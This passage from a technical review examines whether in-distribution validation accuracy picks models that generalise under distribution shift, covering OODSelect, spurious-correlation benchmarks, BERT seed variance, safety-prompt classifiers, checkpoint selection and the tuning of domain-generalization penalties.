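Even where the line is real, it describes an average over all the target images. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, of whom 100 have a collapsed lung, and 70 of those already have a chest tube. Network A ignores tubes and is right on 80% of patients in every group. Network B relies on tubes. It is right on 98% of the treated patients, 50% of the untreated ones and 85% of the healthy ones. B's overall accuracy is

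(0.98 × 70 + 0.50 × 30 + 0.85 × 100) / 200 = 84.3%.

B beats A by 4.3 points overall but is 30 points worse on the untreated patients, whom a doctor most needs the network to find. If tubes are about as common in the validation data as among the hospital's patients, selecting by validation accuracy favors B, with zero regret on the hospital as a whole.

Here the groups are known. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues built a method called OODSelect to find such groups when nobody has labelled them. They record every model's result on every target image in a matrix Z, where Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i classifies image j correctly and 0 otherwise. A second list, s, marks which images are in the subset. Model i's accuracy on the subset is then

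Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ sⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ.

OODSelect looks for the subset of a given size S on which this accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so each sⱼ can take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. The method follows the gradient of

correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the subset) + λ (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²,

which it tries to make as small as possible. The second term keeps the subset close to the required size. The models and their ID accuracies stay the same throughout, and only the choice of target images changes.

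The researchers ran the search for many subset sizes. They call a correlation below −0.3 an inverse trend and recommend using the largest subset that shows one. The table lists that subset for each target, with its share of the target set.

| Target | Largest subset | Share | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
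| Camelyon17, hospital B | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital A | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| TerraIncognita | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The most striking result is for chest X-rays, where networks trained on four public collections to distinguish X-rays with any abnormal finding from those without one. The target set, MIMIC-CXR, comes from a single institution. For the 55,000-image subset, the correlation is −0.60 in the paper's plot but −0.46 in its table. Smaller subsets also show a falling trend. With 50,000 images, 70% of the target set, the Pearson coefficient is −0.83 and the Spearman coefficient is −0.87. With 10,000 images, both are −0.99. The rising trend over the whole target set must therefore come from a minority of the images.

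The results for some other targets are weaker than the Pearson coefficients suggest. On TerraIncognita, the paper's main example is a subset of 1,000 images with a Pearson coefficient of −0.77, compared with 0.89 for all 6,122 images. The Spearman coefficient for the same 1,000 images is only −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18. On PACS and at hospital B, the Spearman coefficient for the largest subset is positive. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that their conclusions also hold for rank correlations. This is true of the chest X-rays and CivilComments but not of every dataset. For PACS, the evidence that validation accuracy misranks models on any sizeable group of images is very weak.

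### Which patients are affected

MIMIC-CXR includes information about the patients, so the researchers could compare the 55,000 selected images with the full set. The share of X-rays without a finding is almost the same (39% against 38%), so the subset isn't simply one with more sick patients. A label for less common pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, applies to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. That looks like a small difference, but the subset makes up most of the full set. Among the images left out, the share must be about

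(61 − 0.77 × 68) / 0.23 ≈ 38%.

Sex, race and the presence of support devices also differed significantly between the subset and the full set. The paper reports that models that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, including the heart).

The other image datasets have no such records. On TerraIncognita, the selected images tend to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras. The images left out resemble the training data, such as a daylight photo of a bobcat in the middle of the frame. The researchers also had language and vision models describe the selected images, with mixed results. One description for VLCS, a dataset of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, was "x-ray or radiographic".

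However, when the researchers picked the images furthest from the training data according to CLIP, models with higher ID accuracy often still had higher accuracy on those images, so unfamiliar images alone are not enough to produce an inverse trend.

### Would a search like this always find something?

An obvious worry is that an algorithm that searches thousands of images for a negative correlation will find one whether or not it means anything. The worry is justified for the models used in the search. Suppose there are 1,800 models and 2,000 target images, and whether a model classifies an image correctly has nothing to do with its ID accuracy. For each image, the correlation across models will still differ from zero by chance, typically by about 1/√1800 = 0.024. Now keep the 1,000 or so images for which it is negative. The average correlation for a single image is only −0.019, but these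 small effects add up while the rest of the noise averages out. The correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the whole subset is

−0.019 × √1000 / √(1 + 0.019² × 1000) ≈ −0.5.

Pure noise could thus produce a result that looks like a discovery but would vanish on new models, because their chance errors would fall on different images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guard against this well by searching with 60% of the models, using another 20% to choose the best search settings, and computing the reported correlations on the last 20%.

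Using different models for the search and the test does not fully separate the two, because two ResNets with slightly different settings make many of the same mistakes. The researchers therefore also ran a version in which whole families of architectures appear only in the search or only in the test. On the chest X-rays, the inverse trend weakened but remained, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to a few architectures.

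They also compared OODSelect with two simpler ways of choosing images. Random subsets nearly always had positive correlations, and all but the smallest usually had about the same correlation as the full target set, so small size alone doesn't create an inverse trend. To check that OODSelect doesn't just collect difficult or mislabelled images, they then selected the images that the most models got wrong. The correlation on these images was usually close to zero.

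This second comparison is less convincing. For the smallest subsets, the correlation is zero, probably because every model fails on every image, so there are no differences to correlate. For larger subsets in the medical tasks, it is often negative. It reaches −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays, and at hospital B the Spearman coefficient for the 2,500 hardest patches is −0.74.

Wrong labels could produce this pattern in a two-class task. A network that is right about 90% of patients will score 10% on mislabelled images, because its correct answers are marked wrong, while a network that guesses will score 50%. The better network scores lower even though no spurious feature is involved, and it would still be the right one to choose. The chest X-ray collections also differ in their annotation guidelines, so some of the apparent errors may be differences in what counts as a finding.

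Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models that had not been trained specifically on these datasets. Their accuracy on the selected images mostly rose strongly with their accuracy on the ID images (0.94 for chest X-rays and 0.62 for VLCS). If wrong labels were the whole explanation, better vision-language models should also have done worse on the selected images. But this argument may be weak for X-rays, where a general-purpose model may do little more than favour one of the two answers. If the same answer is more common in both sets, models that favour it will score higher on both.

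The researchers held out models but not images, which is the most important gap in their evidence. They computed the final correlations on the same target images that the search had selected. Their result shows that new models of a similar kind will have an inverse trend on these images, but not that the next 10,000 patients at the same hospital will include a similar group, or that anyone could recognise its members in advance. The subsets of different sizes overlap more than random ones would, which the researchers take as a sign of coherence, but searches over the same matrix of results would tend to pick the same images even if the pattern were accidental.

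A stronger test would split the target images in half. The researchers could search one half for a group with a falling trend, describe that group by a recorded attribute, such as a pleural condition, and then check whether the trend also falls for patients with that attribute in the other half. The patient data suggest that this might work for chest X-rays. Until someone runs this test, there is good evidence of inverse trends within these target sets, at least for chest X-rays and CivilComments, but much weaker evidence that the trends reflect stable groups.

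### How much harm is hidden?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the paper, says in Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that in a new setting the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". These percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with an inverse trend, not the share of patients whom the best model fails.

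Correlation does not measure the size of an effect. Suppose that, from the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy falls steadily from 60% to 50% on 1,000 images. Now add 9,000 images that every model classifies correctly. Accuracy on all 10,000 images falls from 96% to 95%, but the models keep the same order, so the Spearman coefficient is still −1. The subset is ten times larger without any more patients being worse off. Leaving such images out would not improve OODSelect's objective, so the 77% for chest X-rays is an upper limit on one way of grouping the images, not a count of people harmed. Even with a correlation of −0.3, the best ID model could easily do fairly well on the subset.

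To judge the harm, a team would need to know the selection regret on the subset. If OOD accuracy on the subset has a standard deviation of 1 point and the pool contains 20 candidates, even a correlation of −0.83 gives an expected regret of only

(1 + 0.83) × 1 × 1.87 ≈ 3.4 points.

With a standard deviation of 5 points it would be about 17 points. The correlations alone can't tell these cases apart.

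Researchers also disagree about which correlations to call spurious. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the view, which they associate with Wenzel and colleagues, that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds over the target data as a whole. They reply that harmful associations, such as those between occupation and gender, can be common in both the training and target data. A model that uses them then scores well on average but badly for people who don't fit the pattern. Both positions are reasonable, depending on the model's purpose. A team that cares only about the total number of errors can ignore a falling trend inside a rising one, but a hospital that must serve every group of patients can't.

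OODSelect is of little direct use before deployment because it needs labelled target data and results from hundreds or thousands of models. It is better suited to checking benchmarks, and the researchers have released their subsets for that purpose. A team with patient records could more simply compare its leading candidate models on each patient group it already knows about at its own hospitals.

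### Benchmarks that favour different methods

Choosing the training method that did best on a benchmark designed for spurious correlations may not avoid these problems, because the best method depends heavily on the benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) showed this using published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and were negatively correlated with those on NICO++. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++. The methods' scores varied about equally on these two datasets (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points), so the disagreement can't be explained by one benchmark being too easy to separate the methods.

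Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. ERM should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they train one network with ERM and another with extra weight on small groups, and compare how well each explains the labels of the worst group in the test data:

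K = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted network) / P(labels | images, ERM network) ].

A high K means that the spurious correlation is a large part of what makes the task hard. K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. These values make the conflict between Waterbirds and NICO++ less surprising, since spurious correlations are apparently not the main difficulty in NICO++.

ImageNetBG, which tests whether networks rely on image backgrounds, met none of the requirements. ERM's accuracy on it had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points across groups. MultiNLI, one of the four datasets that Idrissi and colleagues averaged over, met the first two requirements but not the third.

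For a team with a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K, finding the benchmark with the closest value and using the method that did best there. They tested this by treating each dataset in turn as the new one. For seven of them, they also report the best score of any method, which makes it possible to calculate the regret in worst-group accuracy:

| Rule for choosing the method | Average regret | Largest regret |
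|---|---|---|
| best average over all benchmarks (group DRO) | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| best average over the valid benchmarks (resampling) | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| best method on the closest benchmark | 2.0 | 7.7 |

Discarding the invalid benchmarks helped more on average than using the closest one. The closest-benchmark rule did well on most datasets but failed on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs taken indoors and outdoors. The closest benchmark there was Colored MNIST, whose best method scored 72.3% on MetaShift, compared with 80.0% for resampling. With only seven datasets, this one failure is enough to change how the rules rank.

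All of these scores also depend on group labels, because Bell and colleagues chose every model by worst-group validation accuracy. They therefore compare training methods on the assumption that there is a good way to choose among each method's runs. A team with only ordinary validation accuracy would have to choose both the method and the run with it. Idrissi and colleagues measured large losses when models were selected by average accuracy, which suggests that a poor choice of run could well hurt the team's results more than a poor choice of method.

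## Fine-tuned language models and tests of new combinations

Language models with equal ID accuracy can differ widely in OOD accuracy, as models do on Camelyon17. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI (also called MultiNLI), where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

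They then tested each run on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. A model can get many MNLI pairs right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. HANS contains pairs where this assumption fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor."

| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
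| MNLI, held-out pairs | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| of these, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| of these, passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Guessing would score 50% on HANS. Picking a run at random has an expected regret of 27 points on the word-overlap pairs as a whole and 47 points on the swapped ones. McCoy and colleagues don't report how MNLI and HANS accuracy correlate, so their results show how much the choice of run matters but not whether MNLI accuracy helps in making that choice.

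It probably helps little, because much of the spread on MNLI could be noise. A range of 1.2 points among 100 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 points, or 0.34 for the difference between two runs. Two runs disagree on 6.9% of the 9,815 pairs on average, so the sampling error of that difference could be as large as

√(0.069 / 9815) = 0.0027,

or 0.27 points, which is about 60% of the variance.

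Validation accuracy can even fail to rank runs on new data from the same source. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 runs of the smaller version of BERT on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated real standard deviation was 0.21, so only about 7% of the variance reflected real differences between runs. For the larger version of BERT, whose training is less stable, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points. About 86% of the variance was therefore real, and validation can probably identify the bad runs.

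McCoy and colleagues think that many solutions fit MNLI equally well and that chance decides which one a training run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a later finding that fits this explanation. Runs that do relatively well on the word-overlap pairs and runs that rely on the shortcut lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

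### Does success on one shifted test carry over to others?

A team whose candidates tie on ID accuracy might choose between them using a labelled, shifted test set. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied whether performance on one such set correlates with performance on others. They fine-tuned seven OPT and OLMo2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on up to 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions. They tested checkpoints from each run on the training dataset and on seven other inference datasets.

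Accuracies on two shifted tests usually rise together during training simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues fit a curve f that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, and keep what is left over for each checkpoint:

e = OOD accuracy − f(ID accuracy).

The partial correlation between two shifted tests is the correlation between their leftovers. When f is a straight line, it equals

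(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)),

where r₁₂ is the ordinary correlation between the two shifted tests and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with ID accuracy. If r₁₂ is 0.8 and the other two are 0.9, the partial correlation is −0.05. The two tests seem to agree strongly, but a checkpoint that beats its ID accuracy on one is no more likely to beat it on the other.

The partial correlations showed no general pattern. The correlation between the same two tests could be positive for one model and negative for another, and neither larger models nor a different training dataset made the correlations consistently stronger. A checkpoint that does better than its ID accuracy predicts on one shifted test may therefore do better than predicted, worse than predicted or about as predicted on another. This is compatible with Wenzel and colleagues' finding that accuracy on other shifted datasets added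 information about OOD accuracy. They compared networks with different architectures and training settings, whereas Boglioni and colleagues compared checkpoints of the same model.

### Choosing a language model by ID accuracy

Because the partial correlations control for ID accuracy, they can't show how well selection by ID accuracy works. But Boglioni and colleagues also list each model's average accuracy over three runs, using the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy in each run. These averages are enough to calculate the regret of choosing among the seven models by ID accuracy:

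| Target | Trained on MNLI: regret | Random pick | Trained on SNLI: regret | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI or MNLI, whichever was not used for training | 0.0 | 10.7 | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 17.5 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 0.0 | 10.7 | 16.1 | 10.8 |
| RTE (general inference) | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| HANS | 2.2 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
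| ANLI (pairs that people wrote to fool models) | 15.3 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| PAWS (pairs with rearranged words) | 18.3 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Average | 7.6 | 10.8 | 2.6 | 11.0 |

ID accuracy ranked models better than chance overall, but its errors were large, and nearly all of them came from comparing OPT models with OLMo2 models. After training on MNLI, the largest OPT model had the best ID accuracy (89.0%) but scored close to chance on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, where the largest OLMo2 model scored 67 to 68%. Within each family, ID accuracy ranked the four OPT models in exactly the right order on five of the seven targets and the three OLMo2 models on six, though some of the differences were tiny. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with different pretraining data follow different curves, which may explain why comparisons between families are harder.

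The choice between the two largest models was also nearly random. The OLMo2 model's ID accuracy was only 1.6 points lower than the other model's, with a spread of 12 points over its three runs. If it had scored higher than the other model, the average regret after MNLI training would have been 4.0 points instead of 7.6.

Runs of the same model remain hard to rank by in-distribution accuracy. When the largest OLMo2 model was trained on SNLI, its scores varied much more across runs on MNLI (84.1 ± 5.1%) than on SNLI (98.0 ± 0.1%).

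### Filtering unsafe prompts

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, October 2026) reports both a ranking reversal and a case where ID accuracy ranks models well. The study compared 400-million-parameter models fine-tuned to label user prompts as safe or unsafe with an 8-billion-parameter model that had only instructions and no training on the task.

On held-out prompts from the training dataset, the best of the main fine-tuned configurations averaged 84.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 76.8% for the larger model. On adversarial prompts written to get past safety measures, every fine-tuned configuration scored 8.1 to 23.2 points below the larger model. The fine-tuned models also wrongly flagged 27 to 66% of harmless prompts that look harmful, while the larger model flagged under 3%. Results on a third shifted dataset were mixed. Changing the decision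 threshold wouldn't close these gaps, at least for the fine-tuned models that output a score, because those models also ranked prompts by risk less accurately than the larger model did on all three datasets.

A team that pooled all these models and selected by validation accuracy would have picked a fine-tuned one, with a regret of at least 8.1 points on the adversarial prompts. The comparison is uneven, however, because the validation data come from the dataset that only the small models trained on. Shi and colleagues found the same problem with downloaded image models. The larger model's pretraining data may also have included the shifted test sets.

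Among closely related fine-tuned models, ID accuracy was a much better guide. Alderete and colleagues trained one of the small models to write a sentence after its verdict, and varied what the sentence said:

| Sentence after the verdict | ID balanced accuracy | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| a reason for this verdict | 82.7 | 29.1 |
| a reason from another prompt with the same label | 81.1 | 40.7 |
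| a reason from any other prompt | 80.3 | 44.3 |
| none | 78.7 | 66.0 |
| the same fixed sentence every time | 78.2 | 58.1 |

The Spearman coefficient between ID accuracy and the share of harmless prompts let through is 0.9, but each row averages 9 to 15 runs. Between single runs of one configuration, that share can have a standard deviation of 13 to 18 points, compared with about 1.5 points for ID accuracy. A team could therefore use ID accuracy to choose the training format, given enough runs of each, but not to choose a single run.

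### Checkpoints, and validation loss

Teams that fine-tune language models often select a checkpoint by validation loss instead of accuracy. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this on models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, mostly on mathematics. The test questions resembled the training questions, so the distribution shift was mild at most. In 75 runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the final checkpoint. Selecting by the accuracy of the model's generated answers avoided this drop but was not clearly better than keeping the final checkpoint.

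Chang and colleagues' results also show that noise can easily look like regret. The checkpoint with the best test accuracy was on average 0.97 points better than the final one. But when they chose the best checkpoint using half the test questions, it was 1.33 points better than the final one on that half and only 0.05 points better on the other half, so almost all of the apparent room for improvement was noise.

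### Unseen combinations of known attributes

In compositional generalization, a network might train on yellow apples and green bananas, then have to recognise a green apple. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* tests this with images of simple objects, and compares three ways to choose a checkpoint within each run:

- accuracy on a random tenth of the training data (ID validation)
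- accuracy on one combination held out of training
- a weighted mix, ID accuracy + (held-out accuracy − 100)/10

ID validation had an average regret of 9.26 points, slightly better than the 9.97 for the single held-out combination. The paper places the mix between them, but the 0.71-point increase it reports for the mix would make the mix no better than the held-out combination. Regret here is measured against the highest test accuracy at any point in the run, so noise inflates all three figures somewhat.

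A single new combination is a very small sample of the possible ones, even though one would expect a test on it to resemble the target more closely than a test on familiar combinations. For example, a network that tends to call any unfamiliar blue object a cube will score perfectly if the held-out combination is a blue cube but fail on blue spheres. If a network's accuracy varies between new combinations with a standard deviation of 20 points, its score on one of them is typically 20 points away from its average, however many images of that combination there are. Testing on 16 combinations would reduce the error to 5 points, but none of the 16 could be used for training. The researchers also worry about underfitting. In their experience, models that do well on new combinations often haven't fully learned the familiar ones, so they gave the held-out combination only a small weight in the mix.

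The 9.26 points measure only the accuracy lost by stopping training at the wrong time, and the choice of architecture can matter far more. On I-RAVEN, a set of shapes from visual puzzles, a standard ResNet-18 got 11.3% of the new combinations right. A version with a separate first layer for each attribute got 66.2%, and one with a separate network for each attribute got 76.1%. Nearly all the models in the study's main comparison had perfect ID accuracy. If these three did too, ID validation can't rank them, and picking one at random has an expected regret of 25 points.

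### Validation data from the edge of the training range

With numerical inputs, a team can hold out the outermost part of its data for validation, to imitate a target that lies further out. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compared this with ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out random parts of the training data. The task was to learn sin(x) on one interval and continue it beyond that interval. Of the four candidate models, one used sine and cosine features, two used polynomials, and one used the raw value of x.

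Polynomials can closely approximate a sine wave over a limited range. The Taylor polynomial with terms up to x⁹ is only 0.007 too high at x = π, but it is 12 too high at 2π and about 800 too high at 3π. In 300 trials, validation just beyond the training range selected the sine and cosine features every time. Cross-validation selected them in 81.3% of trials, much better than the 25% expected from guessing. In the other 56 trials it selected a polynomial, which would produce very large errors further from the training range.

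Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on what ID data can reveal. Suppose two functions differ by ε on average (root mean square) over the training range, and a team has n measurements there with noise of standard deviation σ. No selection rule that uses only these data can guarantee a probability of choosing the true function higher than

Φ(√n · ε / (2σ)).

With 200 measurements, ε = 0.071 and σ = 0.5, the probability of choosing correctly is 84%. A similar formula holds for data from beyond the training range, where the functions start to diverge. If they differ by 0.5 there, 20 measurements raise the probability to 98.7%. In the sine experiment, the noise was too small for this limit to matter, and cross-validation failed because the polynomials overfitted.

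In another of their experiments, ID error ranked the models in the wrong order. A model whose features had a frequency 10% too low had half the ID error of a model with the exact frequency (0.004 against 0.008) but about 30 times the OOD error.

Their results on real data are more favourable to ID validation. In one test, models trained on planets close to their stars predicted the orbital periods of planets farther out. The four models in the main comparison ranked in the same order by ID error as by OOD error. In another test, models learned to recognise the protein-coding parts of yeast DNA. Of four versions, the one that did best on yeast also did best on all five other organisms.

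Holding out the edge of the training range for validation works well for the sine wave because the polynomials' errors keep growing toward the target range, so errors just outside the training data show which candidates will fail. New combinations of attributes have no such direction, and success on a blue cube is weak evidence of success on a blue sphere.

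## Why validation selection favours plain ERM

ERM has a good record even on benchmarks meant to expose its weaknesses, and part of the reason may be how researchers tune its rivals. Many domain generalization methods minimize

ERM loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty discourages features that behave differently in different training domains. With λ = 0, such a method is simply ERM. With a larger λ, the network gives up more of these features, including some that help it classify held-out images from the training domains. Its validation accuracy then falls, so validation selection favours small values of λ and the tuned method ends up close to ERM.

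### The penalty weight

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe one method with several values of λ on two possible targets. The penalty suppresses a feature that has become misleading on one target but still helps on the other.

| λ | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, feature misleads | OOD accuracy, feature still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 90.0 | 62 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 89.8 | 63 | 84 |
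| 1 | 88.9 | 67 | 83 |
| 10 | 86.0 | 75 | 80 |
| 100 | 82.0 | 78 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 65.0 | 61 | 60 |

Among the five penalized networks, validation selection picks λ = 0.1 whichever target the team faces. If the feature misleads in the target, this network scores 63%, compared with 62% for ERM and 78% for the network with λ = 100. In a published comparison based on the selected network, the penalty would seem hardly to matter, although λ = 100 beat ERM by 16 points. If the feature still helps, the same choice has zero regret.

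Real searches also vary the learning rate and other settings, and validation scores are noisy, so the choice won't always fall on the smallest λ. But a small λ is nearly always available. DomainBed draws the λ of IRM from between 0.1 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. If IRM behaves much like ERM when λ is below 1, one draw in six gives such a network, and the chance that 20 draws include at least one is

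1 − (5/6)²⁰ = 97%.

This argument holds only if the penalty lowers ID accuracy. A penalty that mainly reduces overfitting can raise validation accuracy, in which case selecting on it gives a larger λ.

A small λ can also be the right choice. Zhang and colleagues varied λ on their unmodified patient records, from values that made each method equivalent to ERM to values that strongly enforced the penalty. Values near the ERM end did best in the target region, where ERM performed no worse despite the shift, and strong penalties could hurt performance significantly.

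### A theorem about the trade-off

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, describe the trade-off more generally. They split a network into a feature map f and a classifier g. C(f, g) is the classification loss on the training domains. D(f) is the discrepancy between the training domains and the unseen domain, measured on the joint distribution of labels and features. They then define

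T(Δ) = the smallest D(f) among all feature maps with C(f, g) ≤ Δ.

They prove that T never increases as Δ grows, since a looser limit on the loss leaves more feature maps to choose from. They also prove that T is convex if the classifier is fixed and the measure of discrepancy is convex, as most common ones are. Convexity means that if there is a trade-off, the discrepancy rises fastest as the loss nears its lowest attainable value, and validation selection favours models in that range.

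The theorem doesn't establish Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that no model can minimize both quantities at once. It allows T to be flat, as it would be if the unseen domain were identical to the training domains. The proof of convexity also requires feature maps that can randomly produce either of two outputs for the same image, and it holds the classifier fixed, although training normally changes the classifier along with the features.

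Their alternative rule picks the network with the lowest value of

0.8 × classification loss + 0.2 × feature discrepancy,

both measured on validation data from the training domains. For the discrepancy they use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard distance between two sets of features. They also discard the checkpoints with the very lowest losses and those in the worse half. The table compares the two rules, averaged over twelve DomainBed methods, which do not include ERM.

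| Dataset | Validation accuracy | Combined rule | Methods that improved | Largest gain and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.4 | 84.0 | 7 of 12 | +2.0, −4.4 |
| VLCS | 78.0 | 78.5 | 8 of 12 | +3.2, −2.5 |
| Colored MNIST, reversed domain | 10.2 | 11.4 | 9 of 12 | +5.4, −0.5 |

The combined rule helped more methods than it hurt on every dataset, but the average gains were small, and average performance on PACS fell slightly. On Colored MNIST, the chosen networks still scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

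One likely reason is that the theorem compares labels and features jointly, while the rule compares only features. In both training domains of Colored MNIST, about half the images are red and half are green. A network that uses only colour therefore produces the same features in both domains and has an MMD close to zero. The domains differ only in how colour relates to the label, which MMD doesn't measure here.

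### Three explanations of ERM's record

The penalty mechanism is only one possible reason why ERM does so well. Alternatives to ERM may be no better on these shifts, or they may have better settings that validation selection discards. Another possibility is that they would outperform ERM when spurious features mislead the models, but popular benchmarks contain too few shifts of this kind.

| Explanation | Validation selection, usual benchmarks | Oracle selection, usual benchmarks | Data where a spurious feature misleads |
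|---|---|---|---|
| equal merit | tie | tie | no prediction |
| selection | tie | alternatives win | alternatives win if the rule can find the right settings |
| benchmark | tie | tie | alternatives win, at least with the oracle |

All three predict a tie under validation selection, so that result alone can't tell them apart. Oracle selection can test the selection explanation, and the first version of DomainBed includes it. These averages come from the tables of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz:

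| | Validation selection | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, seven datasets | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| average of the eight alternatives | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| best alternative | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| ERM, without Colored MNIST | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| average of the eight alternatives | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| best alternative | 69.8 | 71.0 |

Even under oracle selection, no alternative beats ERM's average by more than half a point. Oracle selection does erase ERM's half-point lead over the average alternative, but only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM leads the average alternative by 0.5 points under validation selection and 0.6 under oracle selection, so the selection method can't explain its lead there.

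Validation selection can explain the tie on Colored MNIST, where all nine methods scored between 51.5 and 52.0 when models were chosen this way. With the oracle, IRM reached 65.2 on the reversed domain and ERM 30.0. But IRM was the only method that clearly had a useful network for validation selection to reject. Four of the other alternatives scored between 28.8 and 30.4, about the same as ERM, and two more reached 37.4 and 40.5. A method that uses MMD as its penalty reached 50.2, about the score of a network that had learned nothing.

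### What the oracle could have missed

The oracle can only choose from the trained networks. If one random setting in fifty makes a method work well, DomainBed's search of 20 settings has a 33% chance of including at least one that does. If researchers chose the search ranges based on which settings did well on ordinary validation data, the pool may also contain no networks with much lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy.

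Teney and colleagues object to the use of validation selection in a 2022 study by Angarano and colleagues, as they do with Spawrious. The study compared backbones, the pretrained networks that a method starts from, and found that modern backbones improved OOD accuracy more than domain generalization methods did. The reasoning is circular, because models selected on the assumption that ID and OOD accuracy rise together can't be used to test that assumption. Angarano and colleagues also trained every model for a large, fixed number of epochs, although fine-tuned networks often lose robustness as training goes on.

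The criticism is correct that such a study can't rule out the existence of better models, but the study can still show which backbone or method suits a team that has only validation data. The criticism applies less to DomainBed's oracle, which doesn't discard networks for low ID accuracy. However, the oracle was limited to final checkpoints, so it would also miss a network that was best halfway through training.

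Oracle selection, by contrast, favours methods whose OOD accuracy varies a lot across settings. Suppose ERM and a penalized method have the same average OOD accuracy across settings, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 points respectively. The best of 20 candidates is on average 1.9 points above the mean for ERM and 5.6 for the penalized method, so the oracle would favour the penalized method by 3.7 points even though a random setting of either does equally well on average. The alternatives in DomainBed had wider searches than ERM and still didn't beat it on the six other datasets, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

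### Which rule is fair?

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu and colleagues defend validation selection as the fair way to compare methods. Domain generalization is supposed to work on unseen data, so they count any use of target labels as leakage. They warn that leakage can occur even in a study that follows DomainBed's protocol, because researchers may have used target data to choose the hyperparameter search ranges. They add that validation selection is not the only right way to choose a model and may not be the best.

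*Moment Alignment* takes the opposite view and puts oracle results in its main text. It argues that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on some target data, so selecting on the target is more realistic. This is reasonable only for a team that can label some target images. The study also searched only five settings per method, so its oracle had even fewer candidates than DomainBed's.

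Yu and colleagues' leaderboards show that a method can beat ERM under validation selection. They ranked ten methods with each of three sets of pretrained starting weights, and ERM came sixth, sixth and fifth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of training to reach a flat region of the loss, came first each time, leading ERM by 3.3, 3.3 and 2.0 points. SWAD keeps the ERM loss and has no penalty weight for validation selection to push towards zero. CORAL, which has a penalty weight, also beat ERM each time, by 1.3, 2.1 and 0.1 points. The push towards a zero penalty therefore doesn't stop every penalized method from beating ERM, and ERM's record looks less impressive against a broader set of methods.

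### Changing only the validation data

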